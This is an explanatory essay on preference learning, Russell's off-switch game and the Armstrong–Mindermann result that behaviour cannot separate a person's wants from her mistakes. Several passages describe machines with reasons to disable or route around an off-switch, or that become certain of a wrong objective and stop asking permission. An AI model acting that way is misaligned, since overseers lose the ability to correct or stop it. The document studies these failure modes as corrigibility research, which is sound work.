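# Inferring preferences from irrational humans, and what the difficulty means for Russell's humility principle

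## Russell's principle and how the machine's uncertainty is meant to end

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence research in which a machine estimates what people want from what they say, choose and do. Much of the interest in it comes from a worry about safety. Nobody knows how to write down human wishes completely, and a very capable machine that pursued an incomplete version could do great harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made preference learning the centre of a proposal for keeping such machines under control. Russell (2019), in chapter 7 of *Human Compatible*, gives AI developers three principles:

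1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the machine's ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell's imaginary test for them is to show someone two films, each a full account of a life they might lead, and ask which life they would rather have. Many of his examples feature a human, Harriet, and a machine, Robbie, that helps her. The humility principle requires Robbie to start out uncertain about Harriet's preferences. This uncertainty makes him defer to her decisions, including a decision to switch him off. But his uncertainty shrinks as he learns, so much depends on what he comes to believe. People err, change their minds and disagree, and any of these could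 lead him to the wrong conclusions about what they prefer.

The humility principle addresses a problem with what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine optimizes it. If the objective is to fetch coffee, a plan in which someone might reach the off-switch scores worse than one in which nobody can, because a machine that is off can't fetch coffee. The machine needs only some skill at planning to work this out, not a survival instinct. Shouting at it doesn't help either, since a machine that already has the full objective has nothing to learn from the shouting. The logician Moshe Vardi proposed telling the machine to fetch the coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell answers in chapter 8 that a clever enough machine could leave the switch working but surround it with a moat full of piranhas. It would be better if the machine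 had its own reason to let people stop it.

### Learning what someone wants by watching her

A reward function expresses preferences as numbers by scoring each action in each situation. A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the method behind game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. In 1997 Russell and two colleagues were trying to simulate how insects move, and they faced the reverse problem. They knew how real flies and cockroaches behaved, but not what the insects were optimizing. This puzzle led to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

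The learner can use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences. It starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each possible reward function before seeing evidence, and then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that reward function predicted what the person did. Say Robbie sees Harriet accept a window seat on a flight without opening the seat map. If she cared much about aisle seats, she would probably have looked, so he shifts some probability towards her being indifferent or liking windows. Even this small step depends on guessing that she noticed which seat she had and that she was not in a hurry.

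Plain inverse reinforcement learning has two shortcomings when the robot is meant to help. The robot adopts the human's preferences as its own, so if it learns that Harriet wants coffee, it starts wanting coffee itself instead of bringing her some. The method also assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows a machine is learning from her will try to teach it. Russell addresses both problems with the assistance game, a game in the mathematical sense between a human who knows her reward function and a robot that does not know it but receives the same payoff.

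The first assistance game in chapter 8 shows how Harriet's choices teach Robbie her preferences. Harriet values a paperclip at between 0¢ and 100¢ and a staple at a dollar minus that amount, and Robbie starts out considering every value in that range equally likely. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet valued paperclips at 45¢ and worked alone, she would make two staples. With Robbie watching, that choice would lead him to make 90 more, for a total of 92 staples at 55¢ each, worth 5,060¢. Making one of each leads him to make 50 of each, for a total of 51 pairs at a dollar each, worth 5,100¢, so she does that instead. Making one of each is her best choice when she values a paperclip at between 44.6¢, where 92 staples are worth 5,100¢, and 55.4¢, where 92 paperclips are. Robbie learns from her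 choice only which of three ranges her value falls in, but that is enough for him to serve her well.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same framework to study shutdown. Russell was a co-author, and chapter 8 of the book retells the result with a hotel example. Robbie can book Harriet into an expensive hotel but does not know how she will weigh its comforts against its price. He thinks the net value to her is between −40 and +60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth +10 on average. Dropping the matter, which Russell counts as Robbie switching himself off, is worth 0.

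Robbie can also explain the plan and wait for Harriet to let him go ahead or switch him off. There is a 40 per cent chance that she dislikes the plan and stops him, which gives a result of 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she likes it, in which case its value lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18. Robbie's one objective is Harriet's good, and he expects to do better at it by 8 if she holds the switch. If the trouble of being interrupted outweighed that gain for her, he would book the hotel without asking.

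The result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let u be the value of the plan to Harriet and P(u) the probability density that Robbie gives it. The expected value of acting is the integral of P(u)u over all values of u. Let N be the part of that integral where u is negative and G the part where u is positive. For the hotel, N is −8 and G is 18. Acting is worth N + G. Waiting is worth G, because Harriet stops him whenever u is negative and lets him proceed otherwise. N cannot be positive, so waiting is never worse than acting, and the two tie only if Robbie gives no probability to her disliking the plan. Waiting is also never worse than switching himself off, which is worth 0, because G cannot be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is an instance of a familiar theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Here, the information is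 Harriet's choice.

Waiting only helps, though, if Harriet's choice carries information about what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of the +10 that Robbie expects from booking right away, so he would do better to book. The proof assumes that she knows whether she would like the hotel and acts on what she knows. But Harriet may lack facts that Robbie has, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when human and machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have new reasons to disable its switch. Or she may know what she wants and choose badly, which makes Robbie less willing to wait, by an amount that depends on how he models her mistakes. Russell acknowledges the idealization. In chapter 8 he compares the rational human to the engineer's perfectly rigid beam, then concedes that the human case is probably worse,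 because people are not even close to rational.

### Certain and right, or certain and wrong

If Robbie defers because he is uncertain, he might stop deferring once he has watched Harriet for long enough. Russell asks about this in chapter 8 and answers "yes and yes".

Robbie's uncertainty can end harmlessly. Suppose Harriet values paperclips at 12¢ and staples at 88¢, and Robbie's prior gives this split some probability, however small. As evidence comes in, he grows more certain and more accurate until he knows her values. He then does whatever she would have done in his place, so she never has reason to switch him off.

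The other yes is the case in which the prior leaves the truth out. Let Robbie be convinced from the beginning that paperclips are worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to Harriet, while the true figure is still 12¢. In the long run he becomes certain that she values them at 25¢. A note to chapter 8 explains how he gets there. Robbie offers Harriet four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. At her real values she is right, since four paperclips are worth 48¢ to her and the staple 88¢. On every hypothesis that Robbie entertains, she has just made a mistake:

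| Supposed value of a paperclip | Four paperclips | One staple | What refusing costs Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12¢ (true, but outside Robbie's range) | 48¢ | 88¢ | nothing; she is 40¢ better off |
| 25¢ | 100¢ | 75¢ | 25¢ |
| 30¢ | 120¢ | 70¢ | 50¢ |
| 50¢ | 200¢ | 50¢ | 150¢ |

Robbie assumes that Harriet sometimes makes mistakes, and that the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as its cost rises. A 25¢ mistake is therefore more likely than a 50¢ one, so her refusal is evidence for the 25¢ value. Suppose each additional 25¢ of cost halves the chance of a mistake. One refusal then doubles the odds of 25¢ against 30¢, and ten refusals multiply them by about a thousand. Robbie ends up at the edge of his range, on the value that makes her refusals the least costly mistakes.

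In this example, allowing for error keeps Robbie from noticing that something is wrong with his list of hypotheses. If he thought Harriet infallible, her first refusal would be impossible on every hypothesis he had, and he would know from the contradiction that the list was flawed. Because he allows for error, he treats each refusal as a slip and carries on. A hundred refusals in a row should make him doubt the list, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on it with one another, and one of them always comes out best.

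By then Robbie is, for practical purposes, a machine with a fixed, wrong objective, and he no longer asks permission. Russell remarks that this hardly matters for paperclips and staples, but would matter a great deal if Harriet were seriously ill and Robbie were trading the length of her life against its quality.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raises a related objection, which he calls "fully updated deference". Once Robbie has learned everything he can, his remaining uncertainty makes no difference to his behavior, because acting under uncertainty that no evidence can reduce is equivalent to optimizing the average of the objectives he still considers possible. He optimizes that average and has no more use for the switch. Rohin Shah, who summarized the book for the Alignment Newsletter, replies that this does harm only if Robbie's beliefs are wrong, since with correct beliefs he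 would know by then that people dislike being killed. That seems right, and it means that avoiding harm depends entirely on Robbie's prior and how he interprets the evidence.

### A prior that rules nothing out

Russell's advice about priors that exclude the truth is "don't do it!" Robbie should give some probability to every logically possible preference. This is easy when the preference is a single number, such as the value Harriet places on staples. That number could even be negative, since Harriet might pay to be rid of staples after once stapling her finger to a table, but a bell curve from minus infinity to plus infinity covers every possible value.

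Robbie's task gets harder if his prior excludes Harriet's true preferences. He would make this mistake without noticing if he assumed that she puts a single value on paperclips, when she values them at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends. Or suppose he is managing the climate for her with a long list of possible concerns, from sea level to invasive species, that omits the colour of the sky. If turning the sky orange slightly improves the listed items, he will do it. Russell therefore wants a prior that allows for an unbounded number of attributes Robbie has not yet thought of. When Harriet's decisions make no sense in terms of the attributes he knows, Robbie should infer that some other attribute is at work and try to identify it. Russell knew of "no working examples" of such a Robbie, though he thought the general idea fitted current thinking in machine learning. Shah considers the approach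 workable in principle but doubts that anyone could have enough computing power for it.

Russell's later statements change this account little. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, written after the book, still makes the guarantee of benefit conditional on the "support and bias" of the robot's prior, where the support is the set of hypotheses the robot gives nonzero probability. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell again said the guarantee holds "under certain assumptions" and listed human "sub rationality" among the important things still to understand. The emphasis has shifted, however. The book allows for a Robbie who eventually knows Harriet's preferences, although the same chapter expects machines to stay "perennially uncertain". InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Russell was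 describing machines that know exactly what we want as an unattainable goal. On that view, the harmless yes is a limiting case in a theorem, and nobody should plan on reaching it.

Working systems have made some progress. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which Russell co-wrote, presents an assistant for the building game Minecraft that handles about 10^400 possible goals, though its designers fixed the set in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, by Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), comes closest to the Robbie of chapter 8. Its assistant keeps a list of goals in ordinary language, and the list can grow. A shopper asks for cake ingredients, then says the cake is vanilla and for twelve people, then rules out dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new candidate goals, ranks them and drops the unlikely ones. In tests on grocery shopping, household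 tasks and coding, this method matched users' wishes better than assistants that kept no explicit list. It still falls short of what Russell asked for, because the candidates are limited to those the language model proposes, and dropping one amounts to giving it zero probability until something in the conversation brings it back. Ma and colleagues say that exact inference is intractable in their setting and make "no claims of optimality or convergence".

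Theoretical work has mostly kept the older assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows her objective and that both players share a prior. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which utility function Harriet has is different from being unsure whether she has one, and adding more candidate utility functions does not address the second uncertainty.

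Suppose someone does build a Robbie whose prior excludes no value for a paperclip. He offers Harriet four paperclips for a staple, and she refuses every time. She may value paperclips at 12¢, or she may value them at 40¢ and turn down good trades because she distrusts anyone who proposes one. If he assumes her mistakes are random, he will settle on a figure below 20¢, the point at which the trade is fair, in either case. To tell the two cases apart, he needs to know how her wants lead to her choices, but he has to learn both her wants and that connection from her refusals alone. Can any prior over her wants, however broad, make up for not knowing the connection?

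## Why behaviour and simplicity cannot separate wants from mistakes

A broad prior over Harriet's wants cannot make up for not knowing how she makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their setting, Robbie knows Harriet's whole policy π, not just a handful of refused trades. He can predict what she would do in any situation, including those that will never arise, and lacks only the explanation of her behaviour.

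Armstrong and Mindermann explain Harriet's behaviour in two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants, with scores from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of her good sense, biases and blunders. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π, so someone who wanted R and planned as p does would behave exactly as she does. Robbie has to find the compatible pair that is true of her so that he can pursue R with better planning than hers.

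Suppose Harriet spends her whole salary every month and never saves. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing spender | to spend | picks what she wants most | a higher limit on her card |
| Short-sighted saver | a comfortable retirement, more than treats today | gives the future too little weight | a transfer into savings on payday, before she sees the money |
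| Indifferent spender | nothing in particular | spends regardless of what she wants | nothing, since no outcome is better for her than another |
| Contrary saver | to save | picks what she wants least | saving for her, and doing the reverse of what she asks |

Suppose spending is worth 0.2 to the short-sighted saver, and the retirement that the money could buy is worth 0.8. She values anything in the future at a tenth of its worth, so saving feels worth 0.08 and she spends. All four Harriets will also spend next month and every month after that.

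### Why more watching does not help

Researchers have known since the early days of inverse reinforcement learning that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) attribute part of this ambiguity to the scale used for rewards. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as scores of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so confusing them does no harm. The rest comes from observing behaviour in too few environments. If Harriet lives in a town without a bank, she may spend because she likes the goods or because she has nowhere to put her money, and an observer could find out by watching her in a town with a bank. Amin and Singh show that a small number of well-chosen environments removes this second ambiguity.

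Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the person acts optimally in each environment. Without that assumption, the second town does not help Robbie, because the short-sighted saver also walks past the bank. A third town would not help either, since π already covers her behaviour in every town. Even with an optimal agent, they do not require their method to identify someone who values everything equally, because any behaviour is optimal for her.

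Telling Robbie what kind of mistake Harriet makes might not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) deals with people who do not discount the future at the steady rate that economists treat as rational. Their behaviour can leave the reward function too ambiguous for an observer to work out what a steady discounter with the same wants would do. If Harriet counts the future at a tenth of its value, for example, she will spend whether retirement is worth 0.8 or 0.1 to her, although she ought to save in the first case and is right to spend in the second.

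### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof, which they call trivial, is to let p return π no matter which reward function it receives. Suppose someone suggests that Harriet's only wish is to swim the English Channel. The planner "spend the salary, whatever you want" turns that wish into the behaviour that Robbie sees. Even complete knowledge of her policy therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that yields π for at least one reward function remains possible.

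Robbie faces the same gap when he uses Bayes' rule. He needs the probability that someone who wants R would follow policy π, which is the sum over all planners of P(π | R, p)P(p). He can't compute that sum without a prior over planners, P(p). Suppose he thinks Harriet is equally likely to want to spend or to save, and he considers only two planners, one that picks the best action and one that picks the worst. If he starts out 90 per cent sure that people pick the best action, seeing her spend leaves him 90 per cent sure that she wants to spend. If he starts out 90 per cent sure that they pick the worst, the same observation leaves him 90 per cent sure that she wants to save. Russell's remedy, a prior that gives every possible preference some probability, broadens Robbie's beliefs about R but doesn't supply P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts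 about what is don't imply conclusions about what ought to be.

Researchers obtain guarantees by assuming something about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a person who is still finding out what she likes. One of its assumptions is that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then serve her well just by copying her latest choice, though no algorithm can be sure of recovering how much she values the alternatives. On that assumption, if Harriet spends for ever, she must want to spend. The assumption rules out the short-sighted saver, who never learns, before Robbie has observed any behaviour.

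A wrong answer can lead to high regret, which is the value lost compared with the best available policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) found a lower limit on regret for a robot that sees rewards only through an unknown distortion. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this limit to preference learning, where Harriet's planner takes the place of the distortion. Whatever policy Robbie follows, there is a compatible reward function under which his regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

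The proof compares a reward function R with its negative, −R. Let V be what Robbie's policy earns under R, so it earns −V under −R. Let M be the most any policy could earn under R and m the least. If R is true, his regret is M − V. If −R is true, the best he could have earned is −m, so his regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever he does, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound.

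Suppose Robbie manages Harriet's salary, and R scores each month from 1 if he saves all of it to −1 if he spends all of it. If he saves everything, his regret is 0 when she wants to save and 2, the maximum, when she wants to spend. If he saves half, his regret is 1 either way. Hedging therefore limits his regret to half of what he risks by committing to one explanation. This is a worst case, and the theorem does not establish how likely it is. Everitt and colleagues found their own version unsurprising, since they had assumed no connection between the rewards the robot sees and the true ones.

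### Preferring the simplest explanation

Results like these belong to a family called No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no method of learning does well on every conceivable problem. The usual way round them is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that when simple problems are more likely than complicated ones, some learning methods beat others, though perhaps only slightly. Real data tend to be simple in the relevant sense, and according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), modern neural networks favour simplicity too. But one referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, in a report published by NeurIPS (2018), thought its main contribution was to show that the same preference would not lead Robbie to the truth about Harriet.

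Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise. The complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in some fixed programming language that outputs it. A string of a million nines has low complexity because one short line of code prints it, while a record of a million dice rolls has high complexity because no program that prints it is much shorter than a compressed copy of the record. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^−K, so each additional bit halves the probability and ten bits divide it by about 1,000. Robbie would apply this prior to the whole pair (p, R).

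Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three pairs that fit any policy π:

- One joins a reward function that is zero everywhere to a planner that returns π for every input. This is the indifferent spender.
- Another uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate score. Its reward function gives 1 to the action that π prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action. This is the willing spender.
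- The last puts a minus sign in front of both the greedy planner and that reward function, which gives the contrary saver.

They call these pairs degenerate. Anyone can write them down knowing only the policy, and could do so for a chess champion as easily as for Harriet.

The degenerate pairs are also close to the minimum complexity. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with Harriet's policy π takes a billion bits to describe. A program can start with those bits and run the planner on the reward function to get π. A few more lines turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that goes through the available actions and keeps the one with the best score. The length of these extra lines doesn't depend on whose policy it is. If they take at most c bits, each degenerate pair takes between a billion bits and a billion plus c, since no compatible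 pair can take fewer than a billion.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the true account of Harriet and every other pair needs an enormous program, and in that language the argument fails. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those that need at most c bits to carry out these constructions. They leave how small c must be to intuition, and what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open problem. The NeurIPS referee objected that c could be large in the submitted draft, and that the number of pairs within the margin grows exponentially with c. Under a 2^−K prior, even a margin of a few dozen bits makes a big difference in probability.

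Penalizing running time as well as length may not rule out the degenerate pairs, even though some may be slow to run. The greedy planner finds the best action by checking each one against π, which means running π repeatedly. An appendix to the paper considers two measures that include running time, one adding the time itself and the other its logarithm. Neither rules out the indifferent spender, because running her amounts to running π once. Neither rules out the willing spender or the contrary saver if the planner may read the program that defines the reward function, because it can then recognize the form "1 for whatever π does" and run π a single time. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof.

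They also consider penalising the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone. That does not help, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is almost empty. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would admit hybrids, such as a Harriet who wants nothing on weekdays and wants to spend at weekends. Armstrong has since said that two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad then replace them. Adding enough information to exclude those too more or less amounts to specifying the right answer by hand.

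### Whether the sensible explanation is longer

So far Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. Later papers often rely only on the results up to this point. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite them for the claim that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, which follows from the first theorem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the further result that a learner that infers the planner and reward function together, with a bias towards joint simplicity, will always face degenerate solutions.

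Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture (in the paper's ninth numbered claim) that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs over the sensible one, the pair that matches human judgements about what is rational. This requires the sensible pair to have a longer description, and they support the conjecture with evidence from psychology. In one experiment on anchoring, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to get the size of such effects right for each person, which adds to its description. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people choose inconsistently, participants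 differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, accepts that the degenerate pairs are simple but thinks this is weak evidence for the conjecture. Every degenerate pair contains some way of generating π. If the shortest way to generate Harriet's behaviour is to write down what she wants and how she plans, then the sensible pair is the simplest, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they contain it. A search that began with the shortest programs would find the sensible pair first. On this view the anchoring results do not support the conjecture, because the odd figures for chocolate and wine are part of people's behaviour, and every compatible pair has to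 reproduce them.

Armstrong answered that the sensible pair must also encode which acts are biases. It has to treat paying more because of a random number as a mistake, and paying more for better chocolate as good sense. From this pair, Robbie could compute both Harriet's policy and how far she falls short of her own wants in every situation. That shortfall is zero everywhere for the willing spender and the indifferent spender, and the same number everywhere for the contrary saver, so these pairs need almost no bits to encode it. The sensible pair's shortfalls are complicated, and the pair can be no simpler than the shortest program that produces both them and the policy. Unless there is a short recipe for getting the shortfalls from the policy, the sensible pair is longer than the others.

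Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for Harriet's policy already computes it from her wants and her planner, adding a map of her errors adds little length. Similarly, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe let us answer "what if" questions that a bare record of events does not, yet they may also be the shortest way to write that record. Armstrong granted that a short recipe might exist but pointed out that nobody has found one.

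Kokotajlo is right that more information does not have to mean a longer program. But his alternative requires the shortest description of Harriet to keep her wants and her planning in separate parts, and he doubts that it would. He expects the simplest generator of a person's behaviour to have many components, and expects people to argue over which ones a machine should respect and which it should improve on. Harriet's might include excitement at the sight of a shoe shop and a resolution to save that fades by the end of the week, and nothing in the program would label one as what she wants and the other as a weakness.

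In an earlier statement of the argument, Armstrong describes a device that presses one button until somebody presses a switch marked X, then presses a second button until somebody presses X again, and so on. X could be overriding the device's wish to press the first button, freeing it to press the second as it always wanted, or changing which button it enjoys. If we cannot tell which from a complete program that fits in a sentence, it would be surprising if the shortest program for a human let us separate that person's wants from their mistakes. The conjecture is probably true, but more for this reason than because biases are complicated.

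### Wants and their opposites

The contrary saver is one case of a construction that works on any pair of planner and reward function, including the true one. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every score it receives and then acts as p would. Applied to −R, it reverses the signs back and returns p(R). So (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and each pair is at most c bits longer than the other. This result is proved and does not depend on the conjecture.

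Applying the construction to the short-sighted saver gives a Harriet who scores spending at −0.2 and retirement savings at −0.8. Her planner reverses both signs, counts the future at a tenth of its value and compares 0.2 with 0.08, so she spends as before. But this Harriet dislikes saving more than spending, so a payday transfer into savings is the worst thing Robbie could arrange for her. He cannot tell by watching which Harriet he has, because the two pairs always predict the same behaviour, so nothing she does changes the odds between them.

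Kokotajlo objects that an argument of this kind would defeat Occam's razor everywhere. Any theory has an alternative version with a few internal parts reversed so that the changes cancel out, and scientists do not worry about it. Armstrong's direct answer, that the razor does work in other fields and so this field must be different, is weak. He makes a better case in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, where he considers a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No data could favour either theory, but a physicist could use the angel theory to predict eclipses and lose nothing. Robbie can already predict Harriet, but he has to act on R, and R and −R call for opposite actions.

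Kokotajlo points out that physicists, too, need more than predictions. They ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a degenerate theory that only lists the events of history would imply that posting nuclear launch codes online would have changed nothing. An experiment can expose that flaw. A twin theory with the signs reversed is harmless in physics because it gives the same answer to every "what if" question, just as it would have made no difference to call electrons positive and protons negative. For Harriet, π already answers every "what if" question about her behaviour, but no experiment on her behaviour gives evidence about which outcomes are good for her.

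The objection still has some mathematical force. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity "fails to distinguish" a reasonable reward function from its negative, but they prove only that the two planner-reward pairs differ in length by at most c bits. If describing the short-sighted saver took ten bits fewer than describing her negative, the prior would favour her by about 1,000 to 1, and Robbie could ignore the alternative for most purposes.

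The theorem doesn't establish which of the two pairs is shorter, though. The sensible pair can be written as the negative pair with two minus signs added, just as Kokotajlo imagines the negative pair as a plain theory with two minus signs added. A loop that finds the lowest score is as short as one that finds the highest, and the shortest description of Harriet might list what she avoids instead of what she seeks. Another reasonable programming language could reverse which pair is shorter. Robbie would then start with odds that favoured the wrong account of Harriet, and he would keep them however long he watched her.

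## Assumptions about human error, and what wrong ones do to deference

Robbie cannot tell Harriet's wants from her mistakes by her behaviour alone. He also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which wants are likely or what counts as a mistake. They think people must already share many such assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Robbie needs assumptions that are precise enough to compute with and also true.

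In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that machines should model human cognition. The Go champion Lee Sedol made moves against AlphaGo that guaranteed his defeat, and a program that assumed he played perfectly would have to infer that he wanted to lose. Russell explains that Lee wanted to win but could not calculate far enough to find the right move every time. A learner with an accurate model of how people search for moves would predict such errors in complicated positions but not in simple ones. But a player who had taken a bribe would also save his bad moves for complicated positions, so the learner still has to assume something about what professionals usually want.

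### Looking inside the decision

Armstrong and Mindermann consider going further and reading the person's decision procedure itself. In their example, recast here with Harriet, she is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has both remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Harriet calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet either could lead her to call.

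The procedure Harriet follows could show whether she wants the money or Bob. If she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she works it out from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob. This is easy to see in a computer program whose variables have names like "chance of winning", but a brain has no such labels. Somebody would have to show that a pattern of activity stands for the chance of winning rather than, for example, the fear of losing. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. In practice, an observer could watch how Harriet plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but only because people make so many normative assumptions when they watch one another.

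Language models might supply some of these assumptions, since they are trained on large amounts of human writing about regret, temptation and folly. A model's explanation for a woman who never saves would probably be that she is short-sighted, not that she picks whatever she wants least. This would rule out the strangest explanations, but it would help less where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, because the training text contains the same disagreement.

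### Learning the errors from data

A machine that mistakes one kind of human error for another can infer the wrong preferences and do harm by acting on them. Suppose Harriet starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She has underestimated the work, as people usually do. If Robbie thinks she overvalues immediate pleasures, he may infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, where they tried to have a machine learn the planner from data.

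They used simulated people, so that they knew the right answers. Each one moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also came in a version that made random errors. The learner saw 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network to imitate the planner. Shah and colleagues then measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the wants that the learner had inferred:

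| What the learner assumed or knew | Average share of the attainable reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, with the true rewards given for 7,000 of the demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting from a perfect planner, with no rewards given | 86.4% |
| Planner learned from scratch, with no rewards given | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates the impossibility result. Without known rewards or a starting point close to rationality, the learner recovered almost nothing useful about what people wanted. Yet on new grids it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the learner that started from a perfect planner.

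Learning the planner also reduced performance. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a learner with an exact model of planning reached 98.1 per cent, while the neural network that had seen known rewards reached 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility. Better networks may since have narrowed the gap, but they would not remove the need for a normative assumption. The method also assumes that a person makes the same kinds of error in every task, which is doubtful, since someone can be reckless with money but overcautious about physical danger.

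If the learner knows what kind of error to expect, irrationality can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with different rewards beyond it. A rational person backs away whichever reward she prefers, so the learner can't tell from her behaviour which one that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes best.

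### How accurate the model of error has to be

Most preference learning still assumes noisy rationality, including much of the training of language models on human ratings. If raters reliably favour the longer of two answers because it looks more thorough, a learner that treats their errors as random will infer that people want length. No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters a lot whether small mistakes in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred preferences.

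Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, even an arbitrarily small error in the learner's model of them can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely with real people. They also proved a more encouraging result under a condition called log-concavity, which roughly means that liking something more never makes a person less likely to choose it. If Harriet already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, a greater love of chocolate can't make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the gap between the model and the person, so improving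 the model lowers this limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues also tested this on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from their flying. Its estimate improved, with no sudden failures, as the researchers mixed more of the players' real habits into its model. This is good evidence for this game, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and human wants leave much more room for confusion.

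Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate, but its method could not tell small errors in the inferred reward from large ones. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measured the errors in the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It proved that if the learner is wrong by any amount about how steeply a person discounts the future, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5, a level at which the inferred reward has almost nothing to do with the true one. A small mistake about the effects of actions is just as harmful, but being wrong about how noisy a noisily rational person is does no harm.

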